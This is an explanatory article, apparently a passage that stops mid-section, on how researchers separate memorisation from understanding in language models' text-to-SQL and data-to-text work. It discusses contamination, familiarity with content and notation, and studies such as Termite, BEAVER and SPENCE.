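# Memorisation and understanding in language models' work with formal languages

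## Formal-language tasks and three kinds of overlap with training data

Language models are programs that predict text, and people increasingly use them to translate between ordinary language and formal languages. A formal language is a notation with exact rules of form and meaning, such as a programming language, a logic, or SQL, the usual language for querying databases. For example, a model can turn an English question into a database query, or database records into English prose. A model may score well on these tasks because it has learned what the notation means, or because it relies on test questions, facts and notations that were common in its training text. Researchers have built various experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

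### Translating into and out of formal languages

Most of a model's learning happens in pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. As Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, set out, a model of this kind gives a sequence of tokens the probability

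p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

and training adjusts the model so that the corpus becomes as probable as possible. Nothing in that objective refers to databases or logic. Even so, a pre-trained model will often do a task from instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training, an ability that researchers call in-context learning.

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into an expression of a formal language that carries its meaning. The resulting expression is a logical form. Take a database with a table `Software` that has two columns, `name` and `developer`, and the question "Which company develops Skype?" A correct logical form in SQL is

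`SELECT developer FROM Software WHERE name = 'Skype';`

When the database runs this query, it returns "Microsoft". To write the query, a model has to match the verb "develops" to the column `developer` and put the name into the condition exactly as the database stores it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, lists both steps among its persistent difficulties, along with queries that combine several tables or nest one query inside another.

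Data-to-text generation runs the other way: the model writes prose that states what a piece of structured data says. The same record can take the form of a triple, one fact written as subject, relation and object:

`Skype | developer | Microsoft`

The sentence "Microsoft is the developer of Skype" states a single triple. Realistic inputs are longer. In the WebNLG benchmark, which Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) use to compare systems in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, an input contains one to seven triples, and the text has to cover them all in a few sentences.

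SQL is only one possible target. In *How Proficient Are Large Language Models in Formal Languages?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) write the same question, how many animated films were published after 1940, in three notations. In KoPL it is a chain of function calls that finds all entities, filters them by year and then by type, and counts the results. In SPARQL, a query language for databases of triples, it is a pattern of triples with variables for the unknown parts. In Lambda DCS it is a nested expression in brackets. An experimenter can therefore change the notation without changing the meaning.

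### Scoring the outputs

The simplest measure for semantic parsing is exact match, the share of generated queries that are identical to a reference query. It is too strict. In an example from Dave and colleagues, the reference query for active employees in the sales department puts the condition on department before the condition on activity. A model that reverses the two conditions scores zero, even though its query is correct.

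Execution accuracy avoids this by running both queries and comparing the results, but a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give the example of a query for people aged 34 or over. If the test database contains nobody younger, a generated query that leaves out the age condition returns the same rows and passes. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a real case in which a query passed without the necessary keyword `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, because the database held none. Strictly, two queries are equivalent only if they give the same result on every valid database, and *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out that Spider and BIRD, two standard benchmarks, supply just one. The problem is worst where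 the right answer is an empty table, since very different queries can all return nothing.

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary SQL queries are equivalent, so Zhong and colleagues use an approximate test. They make small changes to each reference query, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, changing 34 to 33 or removing a clause. They then generate random databases and keep the few on which the altered queries give different results from the original. A model's query passes only if it gives the same results as the reference on all of these databases. On a single database, 5% of the altered queries could not be distinguished from the original. Using a thousand random databases reduced this to less than 1%.

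Execution accuracy can also mark right answers wrong, for example when columns differ harmlessly in order or label (*Taming SQL Complexity*, 2025). Faulty reference queries are a more serious source of error. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Zhu and their co-authors had SQL experts check two benchmarks. They found faulty questions or reference queries in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items they could check. One reference query gives a latitude where the function expects a longitude. When the team corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, and its rank rose from seventh to first among sixteen systems. Such errors especially matter for studying memorisation, because a model that had memorised the reference queries would get credit for repeating their mistakes,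 while a model that interpreted the question correctly would lose points.

Data-to-text generation has no single right output, and the older automatic measures count the words that a generated text shares with a human-written reference. Researchers usually want to measure faithfulness, meaning how exactly the text states the input data, with nothing added, dropped or changed. People can rate this, or another language model can judge it more cheaply. Priyanka and colleagues found that the reference-based measures correlated at 0.62 to 0.92 with one another but at only 0.06 to 0.36 with a model judge's faithfulness scores.

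The judges tend to miss additions that the input does not support. On outputs from two systems for the same 110 inputs, one judge caught all ten contradictions and corrupted names that the human annotators had found, and a second caught eight, but the judges flagged only one of twelve unsupported additions. This matters because a model drawing on its training text would add just this kind of plausible extra fact. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) also reports that one judge put the harm from false input data three to four times higher than another did on the same texts.

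### Contamination, content familiarity and notation familiarity

Even a perfect measure would not show where a model's right answers come from. Overlap between a test and the training text can raise a score in at least three ways.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data. If a public benchmark file containing both the question about Skype and its SQL query ends up in the corpus, a model can reproduce the query without working it out. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* that this is hard to avoid because benchmark creators often take their material from the same web sources as the developers who assemble training corpora. Developers search for overlap, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 by looking for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the corpus. But such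 a search misses semantic duplicates, which are training texts that say the same as a test item in different words. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, even masked or otherwise altered test items can raise scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain.

Asking a model to recite a test also doesn't reliably show whether the test was in its training data. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that one model correctly completed 182 of 250 rows from Iris, a widely used public table of flower measurements, while another completed 5. Every model scored near zero on Adult and Titanic, which are also widely available online. The models had probably encountered those tables too, and a table can plausibly influence a model that cannot recite it.

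Content familiarity is how often the names, facts and database structures in a task occurred in training text, whether or not the test item itself did. A model may never have encountered the triple about Skype as a test item but still have processed thousands of sentences that link Skype with Microsoft. It could then produce the right sentence while hardly using the input. This reliance on familiar facts becomes visible when the input contradicts them. For example, one of the models that Kochelka and colleagues tested was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the historical date. In Text-to-SQL, the familiar content may be a database layout. Tables of students and courses have such predictable columns that a model could guess many column names without the schema.

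Notation familiarity is how often a task's formal language, or one that looks like it, appeared in training text. SQL is common on the web, but Shin and colleagues observe that the special-purpose notations of semantic parsing mostly are not. For tables, a survey quoted in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) suggests that GPT models probably encountered a good deal of HTML and XML in training. Shin and colleagues also found that, with 200 examples to draw on, GPT-3 answered 82% of a sample of calendar questions correctly when it wrote a stilted form of English, and 68% when it wrote bracketed logical forms with the same meaning. A grammar blocked ill-formed output in both conditions, so misplaced brackets did not cause the gap. Notation familiarity could explain it, but stilted English is also closer to the wording of the question, which could help by itself.

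These overlaps come apart, and an experiment that removes one usually leaves the others in place. The Skype example shows how.

| Change to the test | Contamination | Content familiarity | Notation familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions about Skype and Microsoft, answers in SQL | Gone | Stays | Stays |
| Old questions with invented names for the product and the company | Weaker: the sentence pattern survives | Gone for the names, not for the table layout | Stays |
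| Old questions, with invented words for SQL's keywords | Weaker: the question survives, but the published query no longer fits | Stays | Weaker: the grammar still resembles SQL |

A model that does well on newly written questions does not need those questions in its training data, but it may still need training data that covers famous companies and SQL.

### A working test of understanding

The table suggests testing whether a model has learned a rule by replacing the familiar items, names or symbols while keeping the rule the same. A model that has learned the rule should remain as accurate as before. For example, if "Velmora" replaces "Skype" throughout the database and the question, only the name in the correct query changes, and a model that has learned the rule will write `WHERE name = 'Velmora'`.

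The idea owes much to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which treats a task as a function from inputs to outputs under a set of background conditions, and changes those conditions while keeping the general procedure the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, whereas memorising a table of base-10 sums helps only with the first. Across eleven tasks, GPT-4 and three other models from early 2023 mostly stayed above chance under the changed conditions, but did consistently worse than under the usual ones.

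Wu and colleagues also checked separately whether a model had understood the new conditions, for instance by asking for the number that follows a given one in base 9, because ignoring the instruction is a different failure from being unable to add. They found that the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. The likely reason is that bases 8 and 16 are common in computing and so appear more often in the training text. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, on a continuum. Researchers studying memorisation therefore usually need to measure how much of a score depends on familiarity, not just whether it does.

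The test is designed to check only whether a model's accuracy depends on what the experimenter replaced. A model that passes may still depend on something else, and researchers disagree about whether a model can learn meaning in any fuller sense from text alone.

### Comparing falls against a control

Failure on a changed task is harder to interpret than success, because the change may have made the task harder. Wu and colleagues concede this about their own tasks, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to run longer. Similarly, renaming a database column from `developer` to `c17` removes information that any human analyst would have used, as well as a familiar name. Invented names may also break into more tokens than familiar ones, which gives a model more chances to miscopy them.

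The experimenter needs a control that faces the same change but cannot gain from memory. One kind is a system that cannot have memorised the content. Suppose a language model and such a system both take a test in its original form and again with invented names. The numbers here are made up and show two possible results for the control.

| System | Original test | Changed test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
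| Language model | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Control, if the new test is much harder | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Control, if the new test is about as hard | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

The relevant measure is the model's fall in score minus the control's. If the control falls by 18 points, the change made the test harder even for a system with nothing to remember, and memory could account for only 2 of the 20 points the model lost. If the control falls by 3, memory could account for 17. The model's score of 70% against the control's 42% is not evidence that it memorised nothing, because the model beats the control on both tests in either case.

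Non-neural systems can serve as controls for memorisation. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) evaluates a rule-based generator that turns triples into text. It tests the generator on true facts, facts with the names switched and invented entities. The rules copy names into sentences, so the generator cannot rely on remembered facts. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) describes KnowTable, a benchmark that pairs real tables with swapped and obfuscated versions and runs non-neural systems on them for comparison. These comparisons are limited because the inputs that cause errors in a neural network may differ from those that cause errors in a rule-based program. Unusual names, for example, make no difference to the program but might cause errors in a network for reasons unrelated to memory.

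Testing the same model on a second dataset avoids that objection. The experimenter makes the same change to a public dataset and to one the model cannot have seen, perhaps because its owners kept it private. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the public data and from 65% to 60% on the private data, the 15-point difference between the falls is evidence that familiarity helped on the public data. The lower starting score on the private data is not evidence of this, because its original questions may be harder.

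Subtracting points can also mislead when the starting scores differ. In the first made-up case, the model lost 20 of 90 points (about 22%) and the control lost 18 of 60 (30%), so the model fell further in points but less in proportion. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) addresses this by running a group of reference models on the original benchmark and a second one, then fitting a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the second. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. The plain difference between its two scores is only 12 points, which understates the excess because the original benchmark is harder. An excess points to memory for wording if the second benchmark contains the same items in new words, and to memory for particular items if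 it contains new items of the same kind.

The cleanest control is to test the same item with and without exposure, as Singh (2026) did in *LeakScale*. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task offered four possible values, and the correct one was given only in a private record, so a model without the record could do no better than guess. Singh trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the records, repeating each record 32 times. Every task was therefore tested on one version that had seen its answer and one that had not, so differences in task difficulty could not affect the comparison. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. Singh planted the answers in further training after pre-training, so these figures do not estimate how much contamination raises scores on any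 public benchmark. The experiment does confirm that rewording test items is a weak defence against contamination, since the gains were still between 3.2 and 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks.

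## Text-to-SQL on a public and a hidden benchmark

*Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's scores on a public benchmark and a hidden one, because researchers usually cannot retrain a commercial model as Singh did with smaller ones. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

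The public benchmark was Spider, which has 10,181 questions on 200 databases from 138 subject areas, according to *GROUND* (2026). Ranaldi and colleagues used its development set of 20 databases and just over a thousand questions. Anyone can download this set from GitHub, a code-sharing site that is a major source of training text.

### An early check for recited queries

Two years earlier, Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had tested Codex on the same questions. Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. It answered up to 67% of the questions correctly without being trained specifically for Spider. Its training data might well have included the development set, so the team looked for signs that it was reciting memorised answers.

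When prompted with word-for-word pieces of `dev.sql`, the file that pairs the questions with their reference queries, Codex did not reproduce any more of the file. Its accuracy was 8.3% when it was given only a question. Adding the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, raised this to between 57% and 60%, and adding three sample rows per table raised it to 67%. A model that had memorised the pairs should have scored well with only the question. The reference queries also abbreviate table names to `T1` and `T2`, which Codex never did. Codex still scored 60% on a variant of Spider that was not on GitHub, in which the questions avoid naming columns.

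These checks make it unlikely that Codex was copying out memorised queries, but they are much weaker evidence that it had not learned about the databases. `dev.sql` does not contain the schemas, so Codex could have learned those from other files. This could help it even when the prompt includes the schema, because a model might remember which columns link two tables or how values in a table are spelled. The variant does not rule this out, since it keeps Spider's databases and reference queries. The tests on public tables of flowers and passengers also suggested that a model may learn from a text it cannot recite.

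Some of Codex's mistakes suggest that it used knowledge from outside the question. When asked for the city and country of Alton airport, it searched for the airport code `ALN` instead of the name. Rajkumar and colleagues call such errors shortcuts and attribute them to either specific table values or general knowledge from pre-training. Shortcuts made up 14% of the 100 valid but wrong queries the team examined. Familiarity with the content lowered Codex's score here, because a query that relies on a remembered code fails when the test databases contain different data.

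### Building a hidden counterpart

One response was to test models on less familiar databases. *Adapt and Decompose* (Arora, Bhaisaheb and colleagues, 2023) used KaggleDBQA, a set of eight real databases from the web. GPT-3.5 answered only 21% of its questions correctly without worked examples. Ranaldi and colleagues object that a new benchmark is not really new to a model if its data comes from public sites such as Kaggle or Wikipedia. *SPENCE* (2026) rewords Spider's questions but also leaves the databases unchanged.

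They therefore wrote their own benchmark, Termite, by hand. It has ten databases and 202 questions, none based on public resources. They distribute it encrypted, with the password printed in the paper, so that people can open it but automated collectors of web text cannot easily read it. Termite was new to GPT-3.5, but to test the model the team had to send the databases and questions to OpenAI, so some later models may have been trained on them. Rajkumar and colleagues had decided against using Spider's held-out test questions because of this risk.

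For the comparison to work, Termite has to be about as hard as Spider. The two sets are similar on several simple measures.

| | Spider development set | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 20 | 10 |
| Questions | 1,035 | 202 |
| Tables per database | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Columns per table | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Column names that are compounds | 63% | 51% |
| Column names with abbreviations | 10% | 12% |

Termite also uses Spider's four levels of difficulty, which depend on the reference query. An easy query uses one table. A medium one adds a join, which combines tables, or an aggregation, such as a count. Hard queries have more of these, and extra-hard ones may nest one query inside another.

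Ranaldi and colleagues then gave ten people who knew SQL a test of 40 questions, 20 from each benchmark. Each question came with a diagram of the database and three possible queries. One wrong option was an altered version of the right query, and the other was the most similarly worded query from the same benchmark. On average, participants chose the right query for 91% of the Spider questions and 94% of the Termite questions.

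So Termite is not obviously harder for people, but this test could miss a moderate difference in difficulty. Recognising a correct query among three is much easier than writing one, and the scores were close to the maximum. Several Termite databases also have Italian names, such as `recensioni` (reviews) and `voli` (flights). If some of the column names are Italian too, those databases may have been harder for GPT-3.5 for reasons unrelated to Spider being in its training data.

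### Guessing masked column names

Ranaldi and colleagues first tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the databases. Each comes as a dump, a text file of the SQL commands that create its tables and fill them with data. They masked a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the data, and asked GPT-3.5 to restore the names. Only exact matches counted. Averaged over databases, GPT-3.5 restored 33.4% of the masked names in Spider and 13.2% in Termite.

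A model can guess a masked name correctly without having memorised the schema. In Spider's `network_1` database, for example, the table `Friend` has two columns, `student_id` and `friend_id`, and either one suggests the other. GPT-3.5 restored every masked name in that database. Termite is supposed to control for this, but two schemas can have the same number of compound names and still differ in how predictable they are.

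Scores also varied widely between databases. Of the nineteen Spider databases for which the paper lists a score, GPT-3.5 restored all the masked names in two and none in six. The median Spider score was 22%, well below the mean. In Termite, GPT-3.5 scored zero on six of the ten databases and at most 44% on the others.

The paper's results for individual databases don't show GPT-3.5 writing better queries for the databases whose columns it could restore. One would expect that pattern if familiar schemas were raising its scores. On the six Spider databases where it restored nothing, it answered an average of 89% of easy questions, 80% of medium ones and 51% of hard ones, compared with 90%, 77% and 49% across all of Spider. Six databases are too few to settle whether familiarity helped, and GPT-3.5 may have known some of them without being able to name their hidden columns. But the results do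 mean that success at restoring names is a poor guide to how much memory helped with the queries.

### Accuracy with full and reduced information

For the second measurement, GPT-3.5 received the complete dump, wrote a short description of it, and then translated each question into SQL in a separate conversation. Ranaldi and colleagues scored the queries with Zhong and colleagues' test suites and manually checked the 3% of queries that the suites could not run.

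The third measurement repeated this after the team removed the sample rows and the foreign keys, which link a column in one table to a column in another. Without them, a model has to work out from the names alone how the tables connect. If GPT-3.5 remembered Spider's databases, it could fill the gaps from memory, so it should have lost less accuracy on Spider than on Termite. The table gives the scores before and after the removal. The last column subtracts the points lost on Spider from the points lost on Termite, so its numbers should be positive if GPT-3.5 relied on memory.

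| Difficulty | Spider | Change | Termite | Change | Extra loss on Termite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 → 91.1 | +1.0 | 74.0 → 62.0 | −12.0 | 13.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 → 72.7 | −4.5 | 67.1 → 63.7 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| Hard | 48.8 → 48.7 | −0.1 | 28.3 → 22.7 | −5.7 | 5.5 |
| Extra-hard | 30.9 → 29.0 | −2.0 | 31.1 → 29.0 | −2.2 | 0.2 |

With full information, GPT-3.5 did better on Spider than on the hidden benchmark by 16 points on easy questions, 10 on medium and 21 on hard, but no better on extra-hard. If it had memorised the reference queries, it should have done better on the extra-hard questions too. Familiarity with the tables fits the pattern somewhat better, because it would help less where the main difficulty is the structure of the query.

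These gaps are uncertain because accuracy varied widely between databases, ranging from 40% to 100% on easy Termite questions, for example. If we treat each database as an independent sample, the gaps on easy and hard questions are each about 2.2 times their standard error, which measures how much an average might shift by chance. The gap on medium questions is only 1.2 times its standard error. GPT-3.5 probably did better on Spider, but how much better is unclear, and a difference in difficulty that the human test missed could explain part of the gap.

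The third measurement avoids some of this because it compares each benchmark with itself. On hard questions, GPT-3.5 lost 0.1 points on Spider and 5.7 on Termite, which fits the memory account. On medium questions, it lost slightly more on Spider than on Termite, which does not fit. This is a problem for the account because medium questions also involve joins, where remembering how the tables connect ought to help.

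The largest difference is on easy questions, which use only one table, so foreign keys can't explain it. If the 12-point fall on Termite is not chance, it must come from losing the sample rows, which show how a table's values are written. GPT-3.5 may not need these rows on Spider because it remembers the values in Spider's tables, or simply because Spider's questions quote the values more exactly.

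The results for individual databases are less impressive than the averages. Termite has about five questions per database at each level, so the 12-point fall is six questions out of about fifty, and four of those come from two databases. On hard questions, accuracy did not change in seven of the ten Termite databases. It fell from 67% to zero in one and from 40% to zero in another, and rose from zero to 50% in a third. The average fall of 5.7 points has a standard error of almost 10 points, so there may have been no real fall. Spider's stable average on hard questions also combines gains and losses. With less information, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on one database and fell from 62.5% to 50% on another.

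Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates estimates of GPT-3.5's ability on this task. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. The masked names and the higher scores on Spider both suggest that familiarity helped, but the results of the removal experiment, which was meant to isolate its effect, are mixed and noisy. The study also covers only one model and one public benchmark, though the team mentions small pilot experiments suggesting that contamination affects GPT-4 too.

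The obvious next step would be to run newer models on both benchmarks. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) includes Termite in a large set of Italian tests for four openly available models, two of them versions of Llama 3.1. But Termite was the only programming test, so there are no matching Spider scores to help estimate the effect of memory.

### Newer models on private databases

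Most recent work has instead moved to the databases of real organisations. In *BEAVER*, Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from the private data warehouses (large databases for reporting and analysis) of a university, a research laboratory's computing cluster and a housing facility. They have since tested newer models on it. The team collected 254 queries from a month of real logs and reports, then had GPT-5.2 combine recurring patterns from those logs into 8,874 more, which experts checked.

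The best result was 11.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in ReFoRCE, a system that explores the database and chooses among several candidate queries by vote. GPT-5.2 scored 10.8% in the same system, even though it had drafted most of the benchmark's queries. ReFoRCE has reached 62.9% on Spider 2.0, a public benchmark that is much harder than Spider.

The difference between 62.9% and 11.4% does not measure the effect of familiarity alone, because BEAVER is also harder in other ways. Its databases average about 102 tables, compared with 53 in Spider 2.0 and 5 in Spider. Its reference queries average 317 tokens, compared with 145 in Spider 2.0 and 22 in Spider. Unlike Termite, BEAVER has no public counterpart of similar size and complexity.

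Complexity clearly accounts for much of the difficulty. Averaged over seven models, ReFoRCE answered 32.0% of the structurally simple questions that needed knowledge of the organisation, but only 7.2% of the complex questions that did not need it. It answered 5.4% of the complex questions that also needed this knowledge.

Familiarity with the organisation would still help. One question asks about rooms in the "Stata building", which the room table identifies only as building 32. A model has to look up the building number in another table that the final query does not use. It must also work out that the column `MEET_PLACE` in one table matches `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in another, because no foreign key connects them.

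Chen and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helped by putting it in the prompt. When the models received the correct tables, joins and columns, ReFoRCE's average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 18.9%. Adding the relevant facts about the organisation and a breakdown of each question into parts raised it to 25.9%. The highest accuracy the paper reports with every hint is 30.1%. Although the hints supply much of what a model could have gained from knowing the database, about three quarters of the queries still failed on average. In a sample of the remaining errors, the largest group (47%) involved the structure of the query, such as grouping rows at the wrong level.

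Spider 2.0 shows how far scores can fall even on public data. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) cites evaluations in which leading models scored 17% to 21% on Spider 2.0, compared with 91% on the original Spider. Better systems have since scored higher on Spider 2.0, though growing familiarity with the benchmark may have contributed. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain because Jin and Zhu found many faulty items in one version of the benchmark.

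The language itself can also be less familiar. Database products use slightly different dialects of SQL, and Spider uses SQLite, a simple and very common one. *PolySQL* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 16 models dropped by 10.1% on average when they had to write dialects more common in business. One model ranked second on SQLite but ninth on Snowflake, a commercial system. Part of any drop in accuracy between Spider and business databases may therefore come from the dialect rather than from unfamiliar tables.

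Scores on BEAVER have changed little during 2026. In *Beyond the Harness* (August 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 6.3% of 300 sampled questions with one attempt at each. Better descriptions of the tables raised this to 9.0%, or eight more questions. *NIFT-SQL* (November 2026) still lists 10.8%, with GPT-5.2, as the leading result. Both models date from late 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since, so these figures probably understate what is now possible. BEAVER is also becoming less private, because its creators have released an anonymised version that future training data may include.

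The main difficulty in *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is private knowledge, because most of its 1,066 questions depend on an organisation's own rules and definitions, such as how it calculates a business measure. The models could look these up in long company documents, yet the best system answered only 15.9% of the English questions correctly. Even a skilled analyst could not answer most of these questions without reading the documents, so the low score is more a measure of how well models find and apply unfamiliar definitions than of whether they understand SQL.

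## Text-to-SQL questions reworded step by step

Termite has its own databases, which may be harder than Spider's for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Rewording the questions of a public benchmark avoids this problem, because the databases and the correct queries stay the same. If a model does well because it remembers the published questions, its accuracy should fall as the wording gets further from the original. In *SPENCE*, researchers at Oracle tested this with ten rewordings of each question, ranked from most to least similar to the original.

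The team used the development sets of the Spider, SParC, CoSQL and BIRD benchmarks. SParC and CoSQL consist of conversations in which a user asks several questions, and the team reworded only the last question in each.

### Measuring how far a question has moved

GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases. A parser then turned each sentence into a dependency tree, in which every word hangs from the word it depends on grammatically. The paper's example compares "How many singers do we have?" with "How many singers are recorded in the database?" Without the question marks, and with brackets around the words that hang from each word, the trees are:

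```
have(singers(many(how)), do, we)
recorded(singers(many(how)), are, in(database(the)))
```

Paaßen (2018) explains in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* that the tree edit distance is the smallest number of single-node replacements, deletions and insertions that turns one tree into the other. Here it is five. Three replacements turn "have" into "recorded", "do" into "are" and "we" into "in", and two insertions add "database" and "the". At least five edits are needed because the second question has five words that the first lacks and each edit supplies at most one.

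The team ranked the ten paraphrases of each question by this distance. Ranks make long and short questions easier to combine, since five edits are a lot for a six-word question but few for a forty-word one. But rank 10 on one benchmark may be further from the original wording than rank 10 on another.

A second program scored how closely each paraphrase matched the original in meaning, and the team discarded paraphrases that scored below a threshold. Six models from 2024 and 2025 then answered the rest: two sizes of GPT-OSS, two of Llama 3, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. For each rank, the team subtracted each model's execution accuracy on the original questions from its execution accuracy on their paraphrases.

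### Losses on Spider, little change on BIRD

On Spider, all six models lost accuracy from rank 1 onwards, and at ranks 8 to 10 their losses exceeded 10 to 15 points. On SParC, accuracy held steady or rose slightly for the first three ranks before declining, in some cases by as much as on Spider. On CoSQL, the decline began around rank 6 and was milder. On BIRD, accuracy stayed close to its original level throughout, and most models improved slightly at the first few ranks.

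The team summarised each decline with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Take every pair of ranks and check whether accuracy is higher or lower at the more distant one. Then

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs.

Suppose a model's accuracy changes by −1, −4, −3 and −8 points at ranks 1 to 4. Accuracy rises in only one of the six pairs of ranks, from rank 2 to rank 3, so τ = (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. A value of −1 means accuracy falls at every step, and 0 means as many pairs rise as fall. Tau doesn't measure the size of the changes, so losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 points would also give −0.67.

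| Benchmark | Released | Average tau, all ranks | Average tau, ranks 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

The team describes the values on BIRD as near zero, which understates them. Ten ranks give 45 pairs, and a tau of −0.35 means that accuracy fell in about 30 of them, compared with 42 or 43 on Spider. For five of the six models, the decline on BIRD could be chance. All six values are negative, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the models answered the same paraphrases. Accuracy on BIRD probably does decline a little. BIRD differs more clearly from Spider in the size of the losses, which tau does not measure.

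### Contamination or brittleness

*SPENCE* concludes that the older benchmarks are more contaminated. Its best argument is that BIRD has the most complex structure of the four benchmarks, yet accuracy on it changes least when the questions are reworded. If the models simply had trouble with unusual wording, they should have lost accuracy on BIRD too.

The team also checked other explanations for the decline. The paraphrases were about equally long at every rank, so length cannot account for it. For GPT-4o-mini, the decline persisted among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original, which suggests that sentence structure matters as well as vocabulary. In the two models tested, using the most probable output instead of sampling made little difference. The team also inspected some of the failures and found that the paraphrases still contained the words that point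 to the right tables and columns.

These checks help identify what the models are sensitive to, but not why. A model that had never seen Spider could also do worse on differently built sentences. A few months earlier, three of the five researchers had attributed a very similar result to brittleness, meaning a general sensitivity to wording, in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, 2025). They used the same prompt to reword 1,000 Spider questions. Three larger models lost 10 to 12 points on average, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 20. In their survey, Dave and colleagues also treat losses of this kind as a "robustness gap".

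The small model's result does not fit the contamination account well, since larger models usually memorise more and so should lose more from rewording. But each model in the earlier study wrote its own paraphrases, and the small model may have written worse ones.

### Paraphrases that ask something else

A model can also lose points because a paraphrase changes the question's meaning. To check for this, *SPENCE* had people compare 300 paraphrases of Spider questions (100 each from ranks 1, 5 and 10) with the originals. They judged more than 85% equivalent, with no systematic difference between ranks.

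That leaves up to 15% that changed the meaning at least partly. At worst, each of these turned a right answer into a wrong one, so a model that starts at 77% on Spider would lose 0.15 × 77, or about 12 points. That is close to the losses at the most distant ranks, but it would apply to all ranks equally. Changed meanings could therefore explain much of the overall loss on Spider, but not why it grows with distance.

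Changed meanings could explain a greater loss at higher ranks only if their share rose with rank. The team found no such rise, but its sample was too small to exclude a moderate one. With 100 paraphrases per rank, the difference between two ranks has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A rise of that size could add almost 8 points to the loss at rank 10. This is an upper limit, since many slightly altered questions would still get the same query.

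One of the paper's examples has this problem. A Spider question asks for the distinct countries that singers over 20 come from. The paraphrase at rank 8 asks "From how many unique countries" they come, and the model correctly wrote a query that counts the countries. The paper still lists this among the cases where a model failed on a sound paraphrase.

Safarzadeh and colleagues give another pair of questions that they consider equivalent. The original requests three columns for each continent: its id, its name and its number of countries. The paraphrase is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" Nothing in the paraphrase indicates that the id should be returned, and execution accuracy gives no credit for a table with a missing column.

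The results by query type also suggest that the losses are uneven. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points on Spider questions whose reference query sorts the results, but only 5 on the others. Sorting questions made up 22% of the set but accounted for about 60% of the total loss. It is not obvious why memory would matter so much more for these questions. A paraphrase that omits the requested order or states it vaguely could easily cause such losses, though the paper does not test this.

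The size of the loss also depends on which model writes the paraphrases. When *SPENCE* used Llama 4 Maverick instead of GPT-5 to paraphrase Spider, the three models it tested lost 6 to 8 points at rank 10, compared with 10 to 15 in the main experiment, even though the models' exposure to Spider was the same. Accuracy still declined with rank, so the pattern is not peculiar to GPT-5.

### Why accuracy on BIRD might hold up

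The prompt printed in the paper gives the paraphraser the schema and the reference query but not the original question, although the paper's overview says the question was included. A paraphrase based on the query describes what the query does, so if the query does not match the original question, paraphrasing can remove the mismatch and make the item easier to answer correctly.

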